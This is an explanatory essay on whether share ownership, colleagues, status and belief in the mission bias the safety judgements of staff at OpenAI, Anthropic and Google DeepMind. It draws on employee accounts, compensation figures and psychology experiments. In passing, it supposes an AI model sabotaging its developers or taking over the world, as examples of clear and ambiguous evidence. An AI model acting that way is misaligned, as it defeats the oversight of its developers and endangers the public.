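# How equity and workplace culture can bias AI company employees' views on safety

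## What Neel Nanda advises, and why the question arises

Many people who work on AI safety do so at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. They often own shares in their employer, and they spend most of their week with colleagues who build the models. Either could affect their views on how dangerous advanced AI is, how well their employer handles the danger, and what anyone should do about it. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has spoken publicly about how colleagues influence his own opinions. He has also argued that safety researchers can do a lot of good inside these companies.

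Suppose a safety researcher has to judge whether the company's next model is safe to release, and the test results are mixed. A delay would hurt sales and lower the value of the researcher's own shares. The researcher also eats lunch with the engineers who spent the past months working on the model. A decision to release may be honest, careful and right, but neither the researcher nor anyone else can easily tell whether the shares and the relationships with colleagues influenced it.

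In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) described his own case, a real one similar to this. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he eventually led a team that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He was leaving to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. He promised to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but conceded that some risk of distorted incentives would remain. A reader replying to the post asked why he was taking shares at all. The reader wrote that someone whose evaluation might suggest that further training or deployment is unsafe should first make sure they won't lose huge sums by saying so. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* makes the same demand for everyone who does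 such evaluations.

Equity means shares in the employer, or rights to shares, that employees receive as part of their pay. It normally vests over time, meaning that it becomes the employee's own on a set schedule, so someone who resigns early gives up some of it. Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange and usually wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which they can sell some of them. Some employees also make a donation pledge, a commitment to give part of their equity to charity, and the employer may match what they give.

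Anyone who holds equity in a company and also judges whether its product is safe has a conflict of interest, because their judgement affects their own gain. The conflict exists even if their judgement is sound. Critics fear that it leads to motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to favour a conclusion one wants to be true, usually without noticing.

### Nanda on the people around him

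Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out from a model's internals why it behaves as it does. Earlier, he was the fourth person to join Anthropic's interpretability team.

Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda in July 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Wiblin asked whether a safety-minded researcher with strong technical skills would do more good at a company that already takes safety seriously or at one that does not. Nanda's answer was somewhere in the middle. He wants every company that builds frontier models to have an excellent safety team, whatever its leaders think. But he expects that at a company with little interest in safety, certain kinds of people could have a big impact and many others largely would not.

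He then described who might succeed there. They should have experience of getting things done in an organisation, make opportunities for themselves, and be comfortable working every day with people they disagree with, perhaps on quite important things. They also need to think independently. Nanda said that he has some trouble holding on to a view that differs sharply from those of his colleagues, though he can do it with active effort, and that some people are much better at this and some much worse. He advised anyone no better at it than he is that they probably should not take such a job.

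Nanda is describing his own experience, and no measurement supports his account. It still deserves some weight, because a team leader has little to gain from telling potential recruits that working at a company biases people's opinions, and Nanda was inviting engineers in the same conversation to write to him about work. His rule keeps impressionable people away from the companies whose prevailing opinion is furthest from their own, but it does not stop them from being influenced elsewhere. At a company with a stronger safety culture, they would presumably still absorb the opinions around them, and they might find it harder to notice because they would disagree with their colleagues less often.

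Nanda sees this problem outside AI companies too. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, he told the founder of a non-profit that they were likely biased in its favour and could easily be wrong about how much good it would do. In the interview, he also called himself "very biased" when he recalled persuading a doctoral student to drop out and join his team, a decision he still thinks was right. He refuses to state in public how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, or when he expects human-level AI, because he says too many people anchor on a prominent person's opinion without asking whether skill at interpretability makes that person good at forecasting. He thinks members of the safety community outside the companies are generally overconfident about how the future will go.

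In the interview, Nanda discusses colleagues and reputations but not equity. 80,000 Hours had already addressed both social and financial pressures in its August 2024 career review, *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, which lists among the drawbacks that financial and social incentives "might make it harder to think objectively about risks". Its overall recommendation was "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours said such a job could be the most useful one open to some readers, but that some of the roles might do extreme harm.

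In another forum comment, about future funding for charities, Nanda wrote that Anthropic's founders and employees represent tens of billions of dollars. The company listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195*. Employees of a listed company can look up the price of their shares on any trading day, including the day they sign off a safety assessment.

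### Why he still favours working inside

Nanda used to doubt that a safety team could change much. He told 80,000 Hours that he had thought of a company as something like an efficient market, where somebody would already be working on any safety measure that would make money and nobody would allow one that wouldn't. He now thinks this was badly wrong. Financial markets have many people whose whole job is to find and correct inefficiencies, but companies generally have nobody who does that for the company as a whole, least of all for safety. Many useful measures would meet no opposition, but they happen very late or not at all unless a safety team takes them up.

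He gave a cultural reason as well. Many machine-learning engineers believe in fixing the problems that exist today and not trying to predict future ones. Nanda finds that reasonable in many settings, but some safety problems are subtle and take long to fix, so someone has to start early. (It is also a fair example of the sort of outlook a newcomer could pick up from colleagues without ever deciding to.)

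Nanda also said that a company of more than roughly 1,000 people cannot act like one person with one goal. Leaders delegate, groups protect different interests, and staff pass disputed questions up the hierarchy until they reach someone with the authority to settle them. Those decision makers are busy and rely on advisers, so a safety researcher can have a lot of influence as a trusted technical adviser who knows the subject, has no ideological agenda, and can be consulted on hard questions. Nanda cares a good deal that his colleagues call out scaremongering, because he thinks decision makers will otherwise stop listening before something really worrying turns up.

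Only a few senior members of the safety team deal with the rest of the company. The others supply them with evidence that a technique works, costs little and does not interfere with harmless requests from ordinary users. They often write the code as well, since busy engineers are more likely to accept finished code than a request to write it. Nanda's model of the trusted adviser is his manager, Rohin Shah, whom he credits with steering DeepMind in safer directions. He gave no example of a decision that Shah influenced, and loyalty could bias his view of his manager's influence.

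Wiblin raised with Nanda a doubt held by Beth Barnes, who founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She thinks technical people often join AI companies hoping to sway management, but that swaying management takes specialised skills in persuasion and consensus-building, and they spend their days on research. Nanda partly agreed. He said that joining simply because one cares about safety is probably better than nothing, but that a person with a plan can do much better.

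*Selling out to AI companies is bad*, a blunter piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the same company of 1,000 people and reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that trying to shape the culture made some sense when these companies were small, but that one idealist cannot change the direction of a company of 1,000 with duties to investors and a race to win, and "the influence goes entirely the other way." Nanda would answer that an employee only needs to convince the few people who decide a given question. Yet he admits that a weaker version of the critic's claim about influence applies to him. They disagree about how much a person can change at a company before it changes them, and so far both rely mostly on personal impressions.

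Nanda's caution is compatible with his optimism, because he is advising people on who should join which company and assumes that some should join. The case for influencing a company from inside depends on that caution, since decision makers benefit from a trusted adviser only if the adviser reads the evidence accurately. An adviser whose judgment has drifted towards what colleagues hope to hear may keep their trust, or gain more of it, while telling them nothing they would not have concluded alone.

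This makes the adviser's position delicate in a way Nanda did not discuss. A reputation for being reasonable has to come from colleagues, whose outlook Nanda finds hard to resist. When a safety researcher dismisses a worry as scaremongering, others in the meeting can't easily tell whether that reflects good judgement or a wish to fit in.

### Four reasons insiders may see the risk differently

If employees are calmer or more alarmed about their company's models than outside critics are, motivated reasoning is one of several possible causes.

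Insiders may have better information. Nanda's team works directly with Google's models and knows which evaluations matter to the people responsible for those models, and some of those evaluations are not public. If this explains a disagreement, an outsider given the same access should come to agree with the insiders. But it cannot explain every disagreement, because many insiders lack that access. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

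A second possibility is a selection effect, in which groups differ because of who joins or stays, not because membership changes people. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) illustrates how this can happen. Around the winter of 2022–23, Ivan Vendrov had an offer from Anthropic but was leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI. After lunch at the Anthropic office, a co-founder took him aside to discuss how to make AI go well, and Vendrov said that the government would do nothing until far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely, that he spoke to them regularly, and that they trusted him. Vendrov, recounting this from memory, thinks he decided to join at that moment. A candidate put off by such assurances would have gone elsewhere, leaving the staff a little more trusting of the leadership than the applicant pool without anyone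 having changed their mind. Vendrov also remembers a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and mentioning that all the co-founders had, which hinted at what the group expected.

Selection brings in people who already hold certain views, so what a person believed before taking the job is useful evidence. Nanda met the arguments about AI risk in about 2013, when he was around 14, and found them reasonable, so that belief didn't come from an employer. He is also confident that safety teams inside companies achieve a lot, but by his own account he doubted this at first and changed his mind through working at such companies. He may have learned how companies really operate, and he may also have warmed to a conclusion that makes his own job worthwhile. One person's history can't separate these explanations.

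Motivated reasoning is the hardest of the four to notice in oneself, as Bailey found when considering a job at an AI company (*Jay Bailey's Shortform*). Bailey made a commitment meant to guard against the pull of the money, and almost at once felt far less drawn to the job. This happened even though Bailey had no offer with a definite salary, already had enough money, and lived well below those means. Bailey noticed the effect only by deliberately comparing the two situations, and concluded that feeling indifferent to money is not a reliable sign that money hasn't affected one's thinking. This is a single introspective report, and it concerns the attraction of a job rather than a judgement about whether a model is dangerous. Still, it suggests why sincere denials from employees settle little. If equity distorts safety views in this way, employees' views should shift after they receive shares,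 and shift further in those with more at stake.

Lastly, employees may not be free to publish everything they believe. Carlsmith showed his post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he stressed that he spoke only for himself. Vendrov chose memories he could share without violating the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he had signed. An outsider who reads only what employees publish could therefore think they are content even if most of them are worried.

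## How owning shares can change a judgement about risk

Shares can distort an employee's safety judgement only if the employee receives them, stays long enough to own them, still holds them when a hard decision comes up, and expects that decision to move the share price. The prospect of a loss then has to change how the employee reads the evidence. Company filings and news reports cover the earlier steps fairly well. The last step is a mental one, and the best evidence about it comes from experiments on students.

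### The grant, vesting and the chance to sell

OpenAI pays its staff an average of $1.5 million each in stock, the most of any tech startup in history, according to Fore (2026). Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company expected to spend $6 billion on stock pay in 2025, which is consistent with that average across its roughly 4,000 employees. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has no equity.

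Much of the equity held by Anthropic's staff is in options, which let the holder buy shares at a fixed price, on average $2.91. The rest is mainly restricted stock units, which are shares the company promises to deliver once they vest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) used the final prospectus to value the two together at the listing price of $83 a share. That averages about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, before taxes and the cost of exercising the options. The prospectus gives only totals, so outsiders can't tell how unevenly the equity is divided among staff.

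The restricted stock units account for about $85 billion of the total. None had vested on the day of the listing because their holders had not yet worked long enough, so anyone who resigned in protest that day would have forfeited their units.

New employees at OpenAI used to receive no shares until they had worked there for a year, so anyone dismissed before then got none. This waiting period, known as a cliff, is standard in the industry. OpenAI cut it to six months in April 2025 and ended it that December. The company said it wanted new staff to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received their first shares. It presumably meant technical risks, but the change also protects someone who objects to a release in their second month.

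Until employees can sell their shares, much of their wealth depends on the company. In late 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock, but only from people who had received theirs more than two years earlier, as Fortune (2024) reported. In a tender offer in October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, an average of roughly $11 million each, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026).

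A sale like this weakens the conflict of interest, since someone with $30 million in the bank can afford a bad year for the company. But waiting for a sale may strengthen the conflict, because the company has a say in when a tender offer happens and who may take part. An employee a few months short of the two-year mark has a good reason to avoid a dispute with the company.

Anthropic ran a tender offer in the spring of 2026 at a valuation of about $350 billion. It covered $5–6 billion of shares and was open to people with at least a year's service, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. By November the company's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the listing price. Employees who had sensibly sold shares in the spring to diversify had received roughly a third of the later price, which probably discouraged their colleagues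 from diversifying.

At first, the listing let staff sell only a little more of their equity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) explains that Anthropic capped first-day sales by employees, other insiders and former staff at 10% of their combined restricted holdings. Further batches can be sold from 15 December and over the following year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). For now, most of the staff's equity remains in the company. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on the first day. They closed at $88.30 on the second.

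### What a safety decision could cost an employee

A hypothetical employee has $5 million in company shares and $500,000 elsewhere. A safety test gives a worrying result, the company delays its next model, and the share price falls by 8%. The employee loses $400,000, about 7% of everything they own.

Most employees do not decide alone whether to delay. If a delay would cost an employee $400,000 and their assessment makes it ten percentage points more likely, giving that assessment costs them $40,000 on average. The incentive to avoid a delay therefore grows with a person's influence as well as their stake, and Carlsmith noted in the comments under his post that company leaders have an outsized amount of both.

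At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind and earns most of its money from other businesses, the same delay might lower the share price by 1%. An employee with the same holdings would lose $50,000, less than 1% of their wealth. Alphabet still has some exposure to the specialised companies, because Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026).

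Anthropic's shares lost about 9% between their first and second closing prices, so a fall of 8% is not extraordinary for a stock like this. An employee might get used to market swings that nobody at the company chose. But if a damning safety assessment caused the loss, the employee who wrote it would know they were responsible, and their colleagues might know too.

Safety measures have commercial costs. Anthropic told investors that its safeguards against model theft had delayed the training of a frontier model by more than a month, and that safety measures might affect its revenue growth. In October 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic by listing steps the company had taken in the past year that were good for safety and costly to the business, including strict filters against biological misuse, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies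 based in China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these steps were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

If Amodei is right about the costs of the safety measures, employees with shares bore part of them, and the company adopted the measures anyway. This is evidence against the idea that equity reliably prevents costly safety measures. It is weaker evidence about how often equity does prevent them, because a list of adopted measures leaves out those that someone persuaded themselves not to propose.

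Caution can also raise a company's value, for instance by preventing a scandal, so shareholders have a financial reason to want some caution. But they can lose no more than their shares are worth, however much harm a model does to everyone else, so their financial interest in avoiding a catastrophe is much smaller than the public's interest in avoiding it.

Anthropic evidently thinks financial stakes matter. It reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, recounted that one candidate admitted to the interviewer that they would not be happy. The question may put off a few people who care mainly about money, but candidates can easily guess the right answer.

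Anthropic's governance addresses the same concern. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who can appoint a majority of the board, are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Employees get shares that carry votes on a few matters and have no monetary value. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, people with a very large financial stake in the company could overrule trustees who are meant to have none.

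These calculations measure the incentive but not how much it biases an employee's judgement. Two employees with identical holdings have the same incentive, but one may never think about it while the other lowers their estimate of the danger.

### Whether a stake changes what people believe

Motivated reasoning is easier when the evidence is ambiguous. If a model plainly tried to sabotage its developers, a researcher would struggle to explain it away, whatever they owned. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, described a much less clear case, in which an AI might be able to take over the world and might want to, but nobody is sure of either. Speaking only for himself, he said he would then ask what a pause could accomplish, which he called an inherently difficult political judgement. No test can establish beforehand whether rival companies would pause too,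 so someone who would lose money from a pause can find plenty of respectable reasons to think it would fail.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, describes experiments that show how a stake affects the reading of mixed evidence. Pairs of students received the same documents from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they bargained over a small sum of real money. If they failed to settle, they paid legal costs and a judge's award decided the split. Before bargaining, each student privately predicted that award and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

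Among students who knew their role before they read the documents, those playing the motorcyclist predicted awards about $18,500 higher than those playing the driver, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among students who learned their role only after reading, the difference was about $6,900, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Both groups had the same incentives when they made their predictions, so most of the $18,500 gap must have arisen while the students were reading. They seem to have taken in the evidence differently once they knew which side they were on.

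The researchers also found that warning students about this bias did not help, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced failures to settle from 35% to 4%.

Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman tested people in a role closer to that of a company's safety adviser. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), participants read about a fictional company that was up for sale, and some of them acted as auditors advising either the buyer or the seller. They gave a valuation for their client to use, and then a private estimate, with a reward for matching the view of impartial experts. The two sides' private estimates still differed, which suggests the auditors were not merely pleasing their clients. In a 2002 Harvard Business Review article, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described an experiment of this design in which the sellers' auditors privately valued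 the company about 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did.

Because roles were assigned at random, the researchers can be confident that the role caused the difference. This makes the results more convincing than anything known about AI companies, whose employees choose where they work. The researchers can be less sure that money caused the difference, since a role also brings a client or a cause to identify with, and Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman attribute much of their effect to that affiliation. An AI company employee who gave up all their shares might therefore still be biased by their affiliation with their employer.

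The 30% gap found in the classroom also can't be used to estimate the size of the bias at Anthropic. The students played for a few dollars, for an hour or so, on subjects they knew little about. AI company employees have far more money at stake, but they also have years of expertise, colleagues who check their work, and reputations that suffer if they are wrong. Expertise and checking help most when mistakes come to light quickly, as they do with faulty code. A forecast about whether a future model will escape human control may go untested for years, which makes it more like the lawsuit than the code. The experiments still make it likely that a financial stake biases some safety judgements.

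### Two episodes at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a tender offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and the sale later went ahead.

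Employees who hoped to sell their shares therefore had a financial reason to sign. But they had other reasons too. Microsoft had publicly promised to match the pay of those who joined it, the board had explained itself badly, many employees were loyal to Altman, and each could see how many colleagues had already signed. We therefore can't determine from the letter how much the money mattered. The letter is also weak evidence of the signatories' views on safety, because a person can think a company is reckless and still want its chief executive back.

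In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had left that spring without signing. He said the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI then told current and former staff that it would not cancel vested equity, whatever they had signed, and it later told US senators that it had never cancelled any. The senators had also asked about excluding critics from tender offers as a possible penalty. OpenAI repeated its assurance about cancellation but did not address that question. Exclusion from a tender offer could hurt someone whose shares have no other buyers nearly as much as losing the shares. In 2025, employees increasingly complained that the company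 had not let them donate shares to charity since 2022, according to *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*.

These agreements discourage people from speaking. A former employee could think OpenAI dangerous and stay silent to keep the shares, without the money having changed their mind. The auditors in the experiment, by contrast, believed their own biased figures. An outsider hears nothing alarming in either case. Cancelling a gag clause lets people voice concerns immediately, but it doesn't help when someone has sincerely come to believe that there is little to report.

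### The argument under Carlsmith's post

When a reader of Carlsmith's November 2025 post asked why he was taking equity, another Anthropic employee replied first. This employee also held equity and thought it accounted for only a tiny fraction of their bias. They could not recall ever thinking about their shares when they argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. They said that if the value of their shares really drove their behaviour, they would put far more work into reducing their taxes. They readily admitted to other biases, and thought friends and colleagues influenced them vastly more than equity did.

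A commenter objected that not thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. The employee agreed that outsiders had reason to doubt them, but still felt sure of their own case. The point about taxes is similarly weak, because it suggests that the employee does not deliberately chase money, while the critics worry about an influence that nobody notices.

The employee had pledged half their equity to charitable causes, and colleagues with far more shares planned to support similar ones. The employee argued that, even with no equity of their own, they would therefore have about 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This weakens the case for giving up one's own shares. It also means that the conflict of interest extends to anyone who cares about the causes that Anthropic's staff will fund, including people who have never worked there.

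Elsewhere in the thread, somebody wondered whether a person whose judgement could be swayed by shares was right for the job. Someone replied that AI risk is so hard to measure that it will rarely be obvious that humanity's survival is at stake in a given decision, and that "even honorable humans tend to be vulnerable to rationalization amidst such ambiguity". This is close to what Babcock and Loewenstein found. If that is right, shares could bias even an employee who would certainly give up a fortune to save the world, because that employee may never face a choice that looks like that.

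Carlsmith took the conflict more seriously than his future colleague did. He wrote that equity can bias a person's beliefs, and that someone who sees the danger clearly may still prefer the money. He thought refusing equity would do much to solve both problems, though an employee might still keep quiet to protect a cash salary. But he was reluctant to turn down so much money. He wanted to be able to give some of it away, and he also mentioned security, funding his own projects, helping his family and perhaps raising children. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider once he knew the job better.

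His candour is useful because it shows how many different things the money can represent. But he still decides whether to give up the shares, even though he says they may be biasing him, and he will probably have more of them each year.

### Equity as insurance, and shares in the family

The writer Jasmine Sun has discussed another reason people hold on to equity, the belief that it insures them against an economy dominated by AI. If AI systems come to do most paid work, wages could collapse while the companies that own the systems collect much of the income. Shareholders would then be protected from a loss that would hurt people who rely only on wages.

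For someone who believes this, losing 7% of their wealth means losing 7% of their family's protection against that future. The usual advice to sell and diversify also looks less attractive, since ordinary shares and savings might not pay off in the same way. The belief probably appeals most to people who expect AI to become extremely powerful, including many safety researchers. Their shares would be worthless as insurance in the outcome they fear most, which is AI killing everyone. Shareholders therefore benefit from AI that is powerful and at least safe enough to leave property rights intact.

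A person can have a large stake without receiving any stock from an employer. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a policy paper he wrote before joining Anthropic, he disclosed financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. A rule against giving risk evaluators equity would not have covered this, and he could not have removed the conflict by declining shares.

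## How colleagues, friends and company culture shape beliefs

The Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's post also admitted to other biases, including the influence of the people around them, a secure and prestigious job, a reluctance to hurt anyone's feelings, and the appeal of being in the know. Another commenter recalled an earlier argument that people's judgement is probably distorted more by all their friends and colleagues believing something than by equity. The commenter thought this might be true, but concluded that safety staff should both decline equity and plan for their friends' influence.

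The influences of equity and workplace culture are hard to compare because at an AI company they usually push beliefs in the same direction. Colleagues can also affect beliefs in several ways, each of which should have different observable effects.

### Hearing the same arguments every fortnight

Dario Amodei talks to Anthropic's whole staff twice a month, in sessions that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". He also sends them essays and long memos. He spends 40% of his time on the company's culture, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

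The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos for a November 2026 report. It concluded that Amodei's talks and writing had established several beliefs that people inside the company treat as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reprints long extracts from the report.

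Employees who hear company leaders argue for a position every fortnight learn the argument well, including the answers to the usual objections. They hear the opposing argument less often, and mostly from people who reject it. If repetition changes minds, new employees' views should shift most towards the company's on the subjects its leaders discuss most, such as China, and hardly at all on subjects that nobody raises. Their views should also shift part of the way back after they leave.

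Vendrov remembers experiencing this as a newcomer, when the company had about forty people. By November 2022 he doubted that its approach to making AI safe would keep working as models became more capable. But he suppressed his doubts because he thought his colleagues were brilliant, found the leadership very responsive to criticism, and knew he was too fond of his own grand theories. In December a friend told him that he was obviously unhappy, and he agreed. He felt that the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the debates about it, and he decided that he needed better arguments.

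Vendrov may have lost every argument because his colleagues were right, or because he was a junior newcomer facing people who had been practising their case for a year or more. His account doesn't show which, and he warns that he remembers the emotional moments best. But his doubts survived, and he later lay awake at 2 am worrying about the "traumatized bureaucrat" he thought the company was turning its models into. His story is better evidence that doubters may keep quiet than that they come to agree.

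### The cost of disagreeing

Vendrov also remembers a lunch where someone said that they were all there because they worried about AI destroying humanity. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was really cool. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the subject changed. Nobody was unkind, but a newcomer could easily tell that worry was the more comfortable opinion to express at Anthropic in 2022.

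In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch studied how people respond when everyone around them gives an answer that is plainly wrong. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated and extended his experiment in *The power of social influence* (2023), with 210 participants. Each participant sat with five people who were secretly working for the researchers, and the group judged the lengths of lines. When the five gave a wrong answer, the participant also answered wrongly 33% of the time, about as often as in Asch's original study.

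Franzen and Mader also paid some participants, chosen at random, for correct answers, and this group's error rate was 25%. The researchers then asked for opinions on political statements, which have no correct answer, and found a conformity rate of 38%. Questions about AI risk resemble the political statements more than the line-judging task, since nobody can settle them by simple measurement.

The payments in the experiment reduced conformity without ending it, which gives some support to the claim that social pressure can outweigh money. But the sums were small, and they rewarded accuracy, which worked against the pressure to conform. Equity rewards the company's success, so it may instead add to the pressure from colleagues.

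Participants also had to answer aloud, so the researchers measured what people were willing to say, and some may have known that the group was wrong. Participants had only just met the others in the group, whereas an employee may have spent years with colleagues and be close friends with several of them. That makes it harder to disagree, but it also gives the employee good reason to trust a colleague's judgement on subjects the colleague knows well.

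Most answers in the line task were correct despite the pressure, which fits Nanda's impression that some people hold on to a dissenting view much better than others. It may be hard to tell in advance who they are. Franzen and Mader tested intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits, and only openness to experience had a convincing link with conformity. A company therefore shouldn't assume that very clever employees will resist the group.

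If the consequences of disagreeing keep AI company employees quiet, they should express more doubt in an anonymous survey than in a meeting, and each doubter should underestimate how many colleagues agree. One former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind described something similar in an online discussion, recalling "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, though in hindsight they could often find nothing specific that had been worth fearing. For a time at OpenAI they hardly cared whether they stayed or left, yet they still feared making people angry enough to fire them. Their fear was therefore presumably not mainly about losing pay.

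### Status and secrets

The employee who listed their own biases mentioned "inner ring dynamics". The phrase comes from C. S. Lewis, whose 1944 lecture described the desire to belong to the small group that really knows what is going on. AI companies have a lot to offer someone with that desire. Vendrov decided to join after a co-founder mentioned his contacts in Washington, and a few months later an FBI agent told a staff meeting that several foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting the company.

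Employees' secret information is often real and relevant, so they are right to discount some of what outside critics say. Deferring to insiders on questions that the secrets don't bear on would be a sign of bias. For example, an employee can learn nothing from a model's test results about whether the Chinese government would honour a treaty. If employees dismiss outsiders on that question too, because outsiders "don't know what we know", they are probably responding to status.

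People who value access also have a reason to avoid seeming difficult, since a researcher with that reputation may stop getting invitations to the meetings where colleagues discuss the most sensitive results. Even if the researcher kept their job and all their shares, they would know less and have less influence. Researchers may therefore reasonably tell themselves that a little tact now will let them do more good later, which is easy to believe because it could be true.

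### Believing in the mission

The most detailed account of how a company's mission can affect judgement comes from a former Anthropic manager. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining in October 2024, rising to lead a research infrastructure team, and resigning about three months before publishing the letter in late November 2026.

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company selects for altruistic people. But employees who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can more easily justify relaxing a safety principle to keep up. Zarkesh says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do any research on making models more capable. It later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as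 desirable.

The letter also argues that this reasoning depends on distrusting competitors. Anthropic's staff have an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, because the better they think of it, the harder it is to defend their own speed on safety grounds. Zarkesh felt this personally, and found it deeply unsettling to consider that work they had been proud of might have made the world worse. That possibility became harder to dismiss as rival companies came to share many of Anthropic's concerns.

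A former employee who left in 2026 described the reasoning less sympathetically to the Washington Post, according to extracts on Slashdot: "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power."

Employees can have this bias even if they are worried about AI. If it exists, staff at each company are likely to trust their employer more than neutral observers do, and to be more sceptical of good news about a rival's safety work than of similar news about their own company's. Selling their shares is unlikely to change these views much.

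Zarkesh had doubts while at Anthropic, but "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". The letter attributes this partly to working among intelligent, well-meaning people with the same biases. This suggests that employees can doubt their company and still underestimate their own bias.

After leaving, Zarkesh spent much of the next three months in hundreds of conversations with staff at other companies, people in AI safety, and journalists. Those conversations could have corrected Zarkesh's view or replaced one group's influence with another's. The letter praises OpenAI for publishing closely guarded measurements of how fast its models are improving, and calls this "a true olive branch". Former colleagues might see that praise as a fair judgement free of company loyalty, or as a sign that competitors had won Zarkesh over.

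People who work on AI safety outside the companies also face social pressure. Transformer describes a field in which researchers sometimes live with, date and socialise online only with one another, and quotes a group of academics who worry that researchers concerned about rogue AI may over-interpret the behaviour they study. An employee who leaves Anthropic to join that field will find different beliefs easy to hold.

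Former employees are also a selected group. Unhappy people are more likely to leave, and those with a complaint are more likely to write about it afterwards. Zarkesh notes that few people leave Anthropic. Someone who left on good terms to start a company and still thought Anthropic's leaders were right about nearly everything would have little reason to publish a letter about leaving. The accounts by Vendrov and Zarkesh therefore show that some employees face these pressures, but can't show how many do.

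### Comparing staff with the public

A survey of the whole staff should avoid some of that problem. In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compared its employees with American adults. It found that 91% of the staff who responded and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

Much of the 52-percentage-point gap may have existed before employees joined Anthropic, so it may not be strong evidence that working there changes people. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. The company also screened recruits with a "culture interview", even for office and policy roles. In a text message that the Washington Post saw, a hiring manager described it to an unsuccessful candidate as a bit of an "are you ready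 for the cult" interview.

The published figures don't show what employees believed before they were hired, so they can't show how much of the 52-point gap between employees and the public comes from working at Anthropic. If 85% of recruits already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 when they joined, and nobody has left, working there would account for only 6 points. If recruits started with the same views as the public, it would account for all 52.

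Even a change in employees' views after they join could come from better information, since they watch each unreleased model improve on the last. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, which suggests they differ mainly in how fast they expect it to improve. Employees might have learned about the pace of progress from internal results, from a chief executive who talks about it every fortnight, or quite possibly from both.

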